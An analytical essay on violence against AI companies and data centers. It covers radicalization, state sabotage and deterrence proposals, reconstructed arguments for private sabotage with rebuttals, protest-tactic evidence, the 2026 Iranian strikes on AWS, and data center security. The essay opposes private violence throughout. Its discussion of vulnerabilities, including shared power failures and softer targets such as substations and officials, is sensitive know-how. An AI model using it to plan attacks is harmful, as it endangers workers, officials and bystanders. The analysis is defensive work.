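Violence carries serious risks for the attacker and usually achieves little. A person who firebombs a house risks years in prison, while the company keeps operating. Most people also think it is wrong to hurt someone over a policy, and those who want to do something about AI can vote, sue or join a local campaign. Many people who dislike AI do not care enough about it to do even that.

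The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compares the path to terrorism to a staircase. Millions of people who feel unfairly treated stand on the ground floor. Fewer people climb to each higher floor, as they lose hope of a lawful remedy, turn their anger on an enemy, accept a morality that permits killing, and overcome their reluctance to kill. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko instead separate radical opinions from radical actions. A person can hold an extreme view for life without acting on it, and someone with no strong views may join in violence out of loyalty to a friend or a desire for status or excitement. Their model seems more realistic for crowds and online groups, where people may act before they have worked out what they believe.

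Attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to who will attack. In an NBC poll from March 2026, women aged 18 to 49 who viewed AI negatively outnumbered those who viewed it positively by 41 percentage points, while men over 50 were slightly favorable. Yet both suspects are men in the two American cases with the strongest evidence of an AI motive, the alleged threat that led to OpenAI's lockdown and the attack on Altman's home. That is unsurprising, since men commit most violent crime whatever the motive.

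Prediction is even harder because attacks are rare. If ten of the more than 40 million American adults who consider AI extremely bad for society attacked something in a given year, that would be about one in 4 million. A person with a trait that made an attack 100 times as likely would still have only about a one in 40,000 chance of attacking that year. A trait can therefore be a cause of violence and still be almost useless for identifying attackers.

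### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

If attacks on AI are part of a general rise in political violence, they should become less common when other political violence does. If grievances created by AI are the main cause, the attacks should follow layoffs, data center approvals and alarming news about AI, even in years when other political violence is rare. Researchers would need several years of consistently collected data to tell these patterns apart.

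Researchers could study the idea that people turn to violence when they are denied redress by comparing places, much as economists did with the Swing riots. They could compare towns where officials approved a data center over residents' objections with towns where the residents won. Attacks are too rare for this, but threats against officials may be common enough. The comparison would have to account for how angry residents were beforehand, because officials may give way more often where opposition is strong.

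An experiment could test whether the accountability gap changes whom people blame. Participants would read a story about someone wrongly refused benefits, in which either a caseworker or software made the mistake. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, readers of the software version should more often blame distant executives or the institution, and perhaps be more willing to excuse damage to its property. The experiment would measure only blame and approval, so it could not show whether either leads to violence.

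The order of events matters most in explaining why an individual attacked. Imitation is the better explanation if the attacker admired Mangione before settling on AI as a target, but if the fear of AI came first, the attacker may have taken only the method from him. Messages and search histories can establish that order, and psychiatric reports can show whether an illness preceded the fear or developed alongside it. Much of this evidence becomes public only at a trial, if there is one.

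## Arguments for destroying data centers, and the replies

People who argue about destroying data centers often confuse three claims. The first is that governments should ban the most dangerous AI development and enforce the ban, with military force if necessary. The second is that rival governments will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The third and most radical is that private people may destroy AI infrastructure on their own authority. A person can accept the first claim and reject the third, just as a person can support taxation by the state without believing that private people may collect taxes.

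### A treaty enforced by airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned for two decades that AI smarter than people would kill everyone. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article in *TIME*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the limit as training methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

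Some critics took this as a call for violence, or even nuclear strikes. In replies collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky said that the strikes would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation. He had once spoken off the cuff about a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons. According to comments on his 2026 essay, he has since recanted and apologized for that remark.

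Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so a threat to bomb a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. A reader of the *TIME* extracts added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither strike led to war. Another reader replied that both strikes hit countries without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

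Another reader thought the plan made sense if the chance of catastrophe was above 99%, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. The answer also depends on how much a strike would reduce that chance and how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war. Even at 20%, a strike that cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, to 15%, and raised the risk of nuclear war by two percentage points might look worthwhile, though a strike on China would probably raise that risk by far more.

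Yudkowsky's proposal concerned only what states should do. In 2023 he gave shooting a city councilor over zoning rules as an example of force he did not endorse. Three years later, someone fired into Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky developed the distinction between lawful force and violence by individuals in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", because it comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, while nobody can learn the rules of every stranger with a grievance.

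One commenter objected that this distinction doesn't always favor the state, because governments can be capricious and Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms that the king was breaking. Yudkowsky had already granted in 2023 that not all lawful force is good and not all unlawful force is bad. His distinction therefore supports a strong presumption against private force but doesn't prove that such force is always wrong.

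Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since worked out the treaty in more detail. They want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning the riskiest research, with verification because members would not trust each other. The magazine Reason quotes a version in which the coalition would destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The saboteurs would be acting for governments, unlike those in the private campaign.

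### Sabotage as deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

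1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate all the others. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the project, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open attacks if that failed.
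4. A state that expected this would avoid the most threatening kinds of development, and might accept inspections to reassure its rivals.

The suggested red line for starting sabotage is "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the red line the weakest part. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals would also struggle to see what was happening inside a foreign laboratory. Under the plan, threats would force states to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because a rival needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism.

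MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restart from them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other and both kept going.

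Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project. Stopping would lose the state about as much as successful sabotage would, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of its AI, such as a wider war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also shaky. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when a nuclear power would strike first. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* a fixed cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so striking pays only if the prize is larger than

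*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, the prize has to exceed 120 for a first strike to be worthwhile if the strike works half the time, and 1,000 if it works one time in ten. A state whose missiles can survive an attack is therefore fairly safe if it waits. But waiting is unsafe in the paper's model of the AI race, because the winner dominates completely and a leader who loses control of the AI ruins the follower too.

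Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM was meant to work by preemption, like efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, rather than by retaliation. They argue that vague red lines can still deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody has defined exactly what would trigger a response. They expect recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They say the danger of war comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

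The last reply is fair, but it defends the prediction better than the plan. States may well sabotage each other's projects, but that might not produce a stable peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is skeptical of the whole framework, and other critics prefer less threatening policies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States more resilient to whatever rivals build, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint.

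Arguments for deterrence between states do not support private sabotage. Deterrence between states is a kind of bargain in which each side can stop, inspect the other and be held to its word, and a company cannot make such a bargain with an anonymous arsonist.

### Three arguments for private sabotage

Few people have written a full defense of private attacks on AI infrastructure. The table lists the three main arguments, reconstructed from claims of responsibility and similar statements. The conclusion of all three is that it is permissible for private individuals to destroy data centers or the things data centers depend on.

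| Premise | Preventing extinction | Protecting nature | Opposing war and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | AI will probably kill everyone | Data centers damage the climate, water and land | AI helps armies and police to kill or oppress people |
| 2. Lawful means | Governments will not act in time | Officials side with the companies | The governments that could stop it are the customers |
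| 3. Effect | Destruction will prevent or delay the disaster | Destruction will reduce the damage | Destruction will hinder the killing or spying |
| 4. Proportion | Nothing is worse than extinction | Nature matters more than property | Lives matter more than property |
| 5. Bystanders | The stakes justify some risk to others | People can cope with what they lose | Few outsiders will suffer |

The Vulkangruppe used a version of the second argument to justify the Berlin power cut, and the cell that burned the Equinix site in Meudon used a version of the third. The writings that prosecutors attribute to the man accused of attacking Altman's home come closest to the first, although the alleged target was a person.

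**Certainty of the harm**

The environmental and military harms are easier to establish than extinction, because some of them have already happened. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and armies use AI to select targets. But the anti-militarist argument also has to link a particular building to a particular wrong. Equinix rents space to many customers, and the Meudon site was still under construction, so it was not yet in use.

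The claim that AI will cause human extinction is a forecast. Hundreds of scientists have signed a statement that the risk should be taken as seriously as nuclear war, but even a 5% chance of extinction could justify that. Governments regularly act on risks that small, but a private person who sets fire to a data center because of this forecast imposes it on everyone who disagrees, without having to persuade any of them.

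Acting alone also makes mistakes more likely, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 1,000 people each consider an attack that would do more harm than good, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If any one of them can act without the others' consent, the attack will almost certainly happen.

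**Lawful means**

Opponents of data centers have already blocked or delayed many projects, so it is hard to argue that they have run out of lawful options. Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI have had less success, but some lawmakers do listen to them. Yudkowsky recounts telling the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers that AI in another country would be just as dangerous. The sponsors then added a restriction on exporting GPUs.

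A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what happens when legal means fail, since technology companies have the money to obstruct them. The worry is reasonable, but losing a political fight is different from being unable to take part in one. The anti-militarist argument is strongest here, because the people an AI system marks as targets usually cannot vote in the countries that supply it. But the saboteurs in France could presumably have voted, protested or sued on their behalf.

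**Whether sabotage would work**

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise of the extinction argument more firmly than almost anyone, but he thinks the third is plainly false. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy its chips. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, Google would appoint someone else. A ban in one country would leave the danger in all the others, so even a person who did something terrible to stop AI "still wouldn't save the world".

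He contrasts this with ordinary activism, where partial success counts. Stopping one coal-fired power plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. It would only delay everyone's death slightly, and by less than 5%, because the remaining researchers would work almost as fast as before.

One reply is that a delay might give governments time to agree on a treaty. But MIRI doubts that even states with cyberweapons and missiles could do more than slow a rival's AI project, and a few individuals can do far less. Their attacks would also discredit the treaty, so they would help only if they delayed AI by more than they delayed the treaty.

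The environmental argument is stronger here, because a data center that never opens uses no power. But the saving may not last. A company that loses a building can rebuild it or run the same work elsewhere, and manufacturing the replacement equipment also pollutes. Attacking an electricity supply is even less effective as environmental protection, since it mostly affects people who do not run data centers. The anti-militarist argument also faces the problem of replacement, because an army that depends on a piece of software is unlikely to keep it in only one place.

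**Proportion and danger to bystanders**

If the alternative is extinction, almost any damage seems proportionate. Someone might reason that an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average, so it would be worth killing a few. But by the same arithmetic, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking a treaty that would have prevented extinction causes 8,000 deaths on average. Enormous stakes make it more important to know whether an attack would help or hurt, but they aren't evidence that it would help.

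Sabotage often harms bystanders most, as it did in the Berlin power cut. Lubrano reports that the railway sabotage at the opening of the 2024 Olympics affected around 800,000 passengers, many of whom may also have disliked the policing that the saboteurs were protesting against. A fire in an apparently empty building can kill a night worker or a firefighter. Outsiders also cannot know who depends on a data center, which may run services for a hospital.

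### Malm's defense of property destruction

The best-known recent argument for sabotage comes from the climate movement. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm argues that decades of peaceful protest have failed to stop investment in fossil fuels. He wants activists to damage the machines that burn or carry those fuels until investors see them as a bad risk and governments ban new ones. He accepts that this is a kind of violence but considers it far less serious than violence against people, which he rejects. He also says that wrecking what people need to survive comes close to attacking them, and by that standard a power cut in winter would be hard to justify.

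Malm also argues that movements people now remember as peaceful, such as the campaigns for women's suffrage in Britain and civil rights in the United States, had militant wings that made the moderates easier to accept. Historians disagree about the British case. The suffragettes' arson campaign stopped when the First World War began in 1914, and the first women got the parliamentary vote in 1918, so the effect of the fires is hard to separate from that of the war.

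Other critics reply that sabotage invites repression, drives away ordinary supporters and lets a small group overrule the majority. Malm could answer that the majority already overrules people in poor countries, who suffer most from climate change and cannot vote in rich ones. That is a serious answer to the objection about majority rule, but it doesn't show that sabotage would help people in poor countries.

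Malm's argument about fossil fuels is weaker when applied to AI. Each pipeline that closes reduces emissions a little, whereas according to Yudkowsky, partly reducing AI research achieves almost nothing. Malm's argument therefore applies best to complaints about a data center's electricity use, but lawful opposition has worked best on those same complaints.

### Evidence on violent and nonviolent tactics

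Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements are statistically more successful. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the mainly violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan credit the difference largely to participation, since far more people will join a march than an armed group.

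Violent campaigns may have failed more often because movements turn to violence when they face more brutal governments, which would make them more likely to fail anyway. Malm objects that many of the "nonviolent" successes included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalization in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Both violent and nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that 8% of violent revolutions and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones had succeeded since 2010.

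The Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 are closer to a dispute over AI policy in a democracy than any of these campaigns. Omar Wasow's 2020 study found that counties near nonviolent protests shifted toward the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections. To measure the effect of violent protests, Wasow used the weather in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people indoors, so rainy places had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the riots shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

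Violent protest does not always cause a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. Many people saw the riot as a cry for help over racial injustice, even if they condemned the violence. Someone who sets fire to a data center at night may attract less sympathy.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of violence by changing only that detail in a story. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarized a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a small but clear amount, a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. These results are stronger evidence that violent protest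 fails to gain the support nonviolent protest would than that it reduces support. Another commenter warned that few researchers want to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that violent movements that win tend to rewrite their history.

**The radical flank effect**

A movement's extreme wing can also change how people see its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. Support for the moderates was higher when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, which made the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

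This is the best experimental evidence for Malm's view of history, but it measures support for the moderates, not the saboteurs. In an earlier experiment with 800 people, the same researchers found that violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for the anti-racists and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed.

The benefit to moderates also depends on the public telling the groups apart. In the experiments, the researchers distinguished the groups for participants, but after a real attack, opponents have an incentive to blur the difference. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (Tan, 2026) called Altman's alleged attacker a "PauseAI member", which PauseAI denies.

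### What campaigners said about violence

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It says the suspect had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had issued a warning over one ambiguous message. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one post from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act," which could equally well be a call for peaceful action such as signing a petition.

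PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign a commitment to be nonviolent and obey the law, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" the two founders of Stop AI because they favored civil disobedience.

Stop AI breaks the law in some of its protests but rejects violence. KRDO quotes the group as saying its leaders are "deeply committed to non-violence in both actions and statements". The group said the suspect had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after hearing that it would. Stop AI had removed both of its founders in 2025, before the attack, over what it called "provocative statements regarding violence".

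Prominent writers on AI risk also condemned the attack, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky mostly argued that violence would fail. Some readers were unsettled because this seemed to imply that violence would be fine if it worked. He denied this and pointed to an older essay arguing that ends do not justify means among humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*: "It would be immoral even if it were effective." *You can't trust violence*, a post by another advocate of reducing AI risk, predicted that terrorism would justify crackdowns on dissent and make international cooperation harder. The practical argument may be more persuasive to readers already tempted by violence, who have probably set aside the moral one.

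### Whether dire warnings incite violence

After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Others blamed warnings of AI catastrophe. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". Tan called the attack the predictable result of an ideology. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argued for milder language and noted that technology industry leaders also talk about catastrophe. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* likewise asked who had first inflamed the debate.

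Warnings of extinction may well have contributed to the attack. The writings attributed to the accused are full of them, and without such warnings he might have feared something else or nothing. But even if the warnings contributed, the people who gave them are not necessarily to blame. Almost everyone who fears extinction has remained peaceful, and the defense says the accused was in acute psychosis.

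Yudkowsky replies that a society cannot let the least stable listener decide what people may say about important dangers. If the warnings are right, silence could lead to everyone's death. He also points out that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 built an international system to limit nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. The comparison is slightly too simple, since some opponents of nuclear power did turn to sabotage in the 1970s, but it does show that a movement can predict mass death for decades and remain overwhelmingly peaceful.

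Free speech does not excuse every way of warning people about AI. Others can check and dispute the claim that AI could kill everyone, but telling a frightened audience that a named executive is murdering their children, and that no government will ever stop it, supplies most of the reasoning an attacker needs. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a few people worried about AI come close to talking this way, and that condemning violence afterward is not enough unless they clearly mean it.

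PauseAI argues that organized campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people without one would be "acting alone, without community, without accountability". Nobody has measured this. The accused had found such groups, but the groups did not prevent the attack. However, Stop AI's members warned the police about their former colleague in 2025, which they could not have done if he had been planning alone.

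## Protecting data centers and the people who run them

Data center owners have long protected their buildings against thieves, fires and power cuts. Sabotage by people who object to AI is a newer worry, and some precautions that work well against accidents are much less effective against deliberate damage.

### Layers, spares and copies

Owners usually protect a site in layers, so that no single barrier has to keep everyone out. A fence and cameras surround the grounds, guards and card readers control the doors, and locked rooms or cabinets hold the servers. Each layer should slow an intruder down and alert somebody, because an unwatched fence does little to stop someone who has plenty of time. Employers also check the backgrounds of staff and contractors, and restrict most of them to the parts of the building where they work.

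Other precautions limit the damage when something breaks anyway. An owner whose building needs four cooling units may install five, so one can fail without harm. Many buildings have two power feeds, plus batteries that carry the load until diesel generators start. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, store copies of data in several buildings.

Long engineering experience supports the use of spare capacity, at least against breakdowns. The evidence for guards and barriers comes mostly from other kinds of sites. For example, the U.S. Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates airport screening as "promising" for preventing hijackings. Attacks on data centers are probably too rare for a similar study, so the standard advice about fences and access is sensible but untested there.

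### Redundancy and shared failure

If a building's two power feeds each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a cause that takes out both feeds at once, such as a flood. If *p* is the yearly chance that a feed fails and β is the share of failures that hit both, the chance of losing both is

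β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term, for shared failures, is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. The second, for both feeds failing separately, is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent failures. The real gap is wider, because two separate failures in the same year may be months apart and never leave the building without power.

A third feed would help little if shared failures hit all three. It would cut the risk of losing everything only from 0.108% to just over 0.1%, whereas with independent failures it would cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.0001%. The owner would do better to remove whatever the feeds have in common.

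Deliberate attack raises β, the share of failures that affect both feeds, because a saboteur who wants to stop the whole building has a reason to damage both. Lightning that strikes one feed hardly raises the chance of a strike on the other. If β were one half and each feed had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both would be about 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. The 1% estimate is also less reliable when sabotage is possible, since engineers base it on past breakdowns, which are a poor guide to how often somebody will attack.

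### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which uses this kind of redundancy. AWS divides its data centers into regions, and each region into physically separate "availability zones", so that if one zone has a fire or loses power, the others can take over, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Drones directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked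 Amazon for supporting the U.S. military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, according to its status posts, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). When one of the three UAE zones went offline on March 1, storage kept working normally. Then a second zone failed, and customers could no longer reliably save or retrieve data.

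The problems also spread to the zone that still had power. Programs already running there mostly kept going, but customers could not start new ones, and many other services failed because they relied on the storage and database services. Customers' control panel for managing their systems also broke down when they needed it to move their data elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

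Software fixes brought back part of the service before anyone had repaired the buildings. By March 3, customers in the UAE could retrieve newly saved files, but full access to older files depended on restoring the damaged equipment.

On March 2 Amazon expected recovery to take "at least a day". By the end of April it expected several months, and it stopped billing customers in the UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, which took that whole region offline. On September 15 Amazon announced that some of the data was permanently lost, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The loss covers anything customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

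Customers with copies in other regions did much better. The database company MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases partly on Amazon's equipment, kept a public log of the disruption, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On March 2, the company reported that customers who had spread their data over several regions could expect little or no impact. Databases in Bahrain were mostly still running that day, and their owners could have moved them. By March 26 the owners could no longer modify them, and by April 1 they could not move them. Customers there therefore had a month at most to leave, while Amazon was still hoping to repair the damage.

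Amazon said most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. But customers are responsible for their own backups abroad, which cost extra and may be illegal if a country requires certain records to stay within its borders. A bank under such a rule could have followed Amazon's standard design and still lost everything it stored in Bahrain.

An AI service is also harder to move than an ordinary website because it needs many specialized chips. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. A company can copy a model to another continent in hours but may find no free machines there to run it.

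The strikes are good evidence about how cloud services fail and recover, but weak evidence about sabotage by opponents of AI. Iran could send drones to two countries and attack again weeks later, which no anarchist cell or lone attacker has come close to doing. A saboteur who damaged one building would more likely cause the kind of loss that Amazon's storage survived on the first day. The strikes also did not make Amazon build less. It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

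### Whether protection moves attacks elsewhere

Better protection may simply lead to target substitution, with attackers turning to easier targets that serve the same grievance. The argument that this will happen with AI has five steps:

1. An attacker wants to strike at AI and would accept any of several targets.
2. The attacker compares the effort, the risk and the likely effect of each.
3. Better protection makes one target harder to attack but leaves the grievance alone.
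4. An easier target is within reach and means much the same to the attacker.
5. The attacker therefore switches, and protection moves some of the attacks it was supposed to stop.

The best evidence on whether protecting one target shifts attacks to others comes from terrorism. In the three years after U.S. airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings dropped sharply, while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). Both crimes could bring ransom, prisoner releases and publicity, so one could replace the other. Enders and Sandler (1993) found this pattern in quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They also found that stronger security at American embassies led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats outside them.

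Airport metal detectors probably get too much credit for the fall in hijackings, because a month after they were introduced, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. A review of five studies of airport security, summarized by CrimeSolutions, estimated that there were about six fewer hijackings per period but about seven more attacks of other kinds. The net change in attacks was not statistically significant, and nearly all the data are from before 1989.

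More recent evidence is mixed. *Target Hardening and Non-State Armed Groups’ Target Selection* (Onder, 2024) found that armed groups in India between 2004 and 2016 turned to softer targets, including civilians, when their usual targets became harder to attack. But *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that tighter security inside the United States after September 11, 2001 had not pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, though attacks on those targets were more often deadly than before.

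Preventing an ordinary crime usually does not lead the offender to commit another one instead. The POP Center, which advises police on crime prevention, describes a review of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. The researchers looked for displaced crime 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread to places or people the measure had not covered. When they checked whether offenders had switched targets, they found a switch in 33% of cases and a wider benefit in 24%. Some switching may have gone unseen, since an offender can move to a crime that nobody reports.

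Committed offenders are more likely than opportunists to switch targets, and people usually switch to something nearby and familiar. This suggests that young men who film themselves knocking over delivery robots will probably not drive to a substation if the robots get sturdier. A cell like Berlin's Vulkangruppe, which has attacked the power supplies of a car factory and a city, is more likely to switch targets.

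No attack over AI so far clearly shows attackers switching from a well-protected target to a less protected one. Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilor, had little protection, but he had also voted for the data center, so the shooter may have wanted to target him specifically. The motive for the explosion at the substation in Mesa, Arizona, is unknown. To detect this kind of switching, researchers would need to know which sites had improved their security and when, then check whether attacks rose at similar sites that had not.

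A company planning its security should consider who or what might become an easier target. Substations belong to utilities and serve homes and hospitals as well as data centers, so damage to one can hurt far more people than damage to a data center. Contractors and construction firms may have only a few employees and no security staff. Researchers work on open campuses and speak at public conferences. In past decades, threats and bombs from animal rights extremists drove some scientists out of their field. Local officials usually have no guards, and their addresses may be public.

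Substitution can increase the harm to people even if the number of attacks falls. Suppose new fences prevent ten fires in empty buildings, but three of the ten attackers target officials' homes instead. There would be seven fewer attacks, but people would be in more danger. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, something like this happened in the 1970s, when the kidnappings that replaced hijackings caused more casualties.

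### Guards and insurance

Large companies can afford to protect their leaders. Meta told its shareholders that it spent more than $20 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2023, before the two April 2026 attacks on homes. Employers would spend that much on very few people, and certainly not on a township treasurer.

It is hard to tell whether spending on executive security prevents attacks, because they are so rare that a company with no guards would usually see none either. The firebomb at Sam Altman's home got no farther than the gate, and the man accused of throwing it never got past the doors at OpenAI's headquarters. The barriers may well have helped, but a clumsy attack might have failed without them. Cheaper ways to protect local officials include keeping their home addresses out of public records and giving them one police contact for threats. There isn't much evidence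 for these steps, but they cost so little that they need less evidence to justify them.

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack, but it helps prevent one only if the insurer requires better security as a condition of coverage. Ordinary property policies usually cover arson and vandalism but exclude war, so an owner may be covered for a fire set by a protester but not for one started by an Iranian drone. Policies that replace lost income often pay only if the insured building is damaged, so a data center may need separate cover for losing power because of a fire at the utility's substation.

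After September 11, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. The Treasury secretary must first certify that an attack was terrorism. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so a prosecutor calling an attack terrorism does not determine what an insurer pays.

### Employees who turn against the work

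Fences and guards do little to stop people who are authorized to enter. The Counter Extremism Project lists employees as a risk because they may have access to a building and knowledge of how it could fail. The man accused of burning the Kimberly-Clark warehouse in California worked for the company that ran it, although his alleged grievance was about pay rather than AI.

An insider who attacks over AI could be a worker displaced by automation or a researcher who has come to think the work will end in catastrophe. There is no documented case of an AI researcher committing or planning violence. The closest precedents are people like Edward Snowden, who leaked surveillance secrets but destroyed nothing. A researcher who thinks publicity can no longer help might act differently, but that is speculation. Several researchers who were worried about safety have simply resigned.

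Screening everyone for dangerous opinions would work badly. If one person among 100,000 employees and contractors will commit sabotage, a test that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else would flag about 5,000 innocent people and probably the saboteur too. The company could not act on the results without treating thousands of loyal staff as suspects, many of them because they care about safety.

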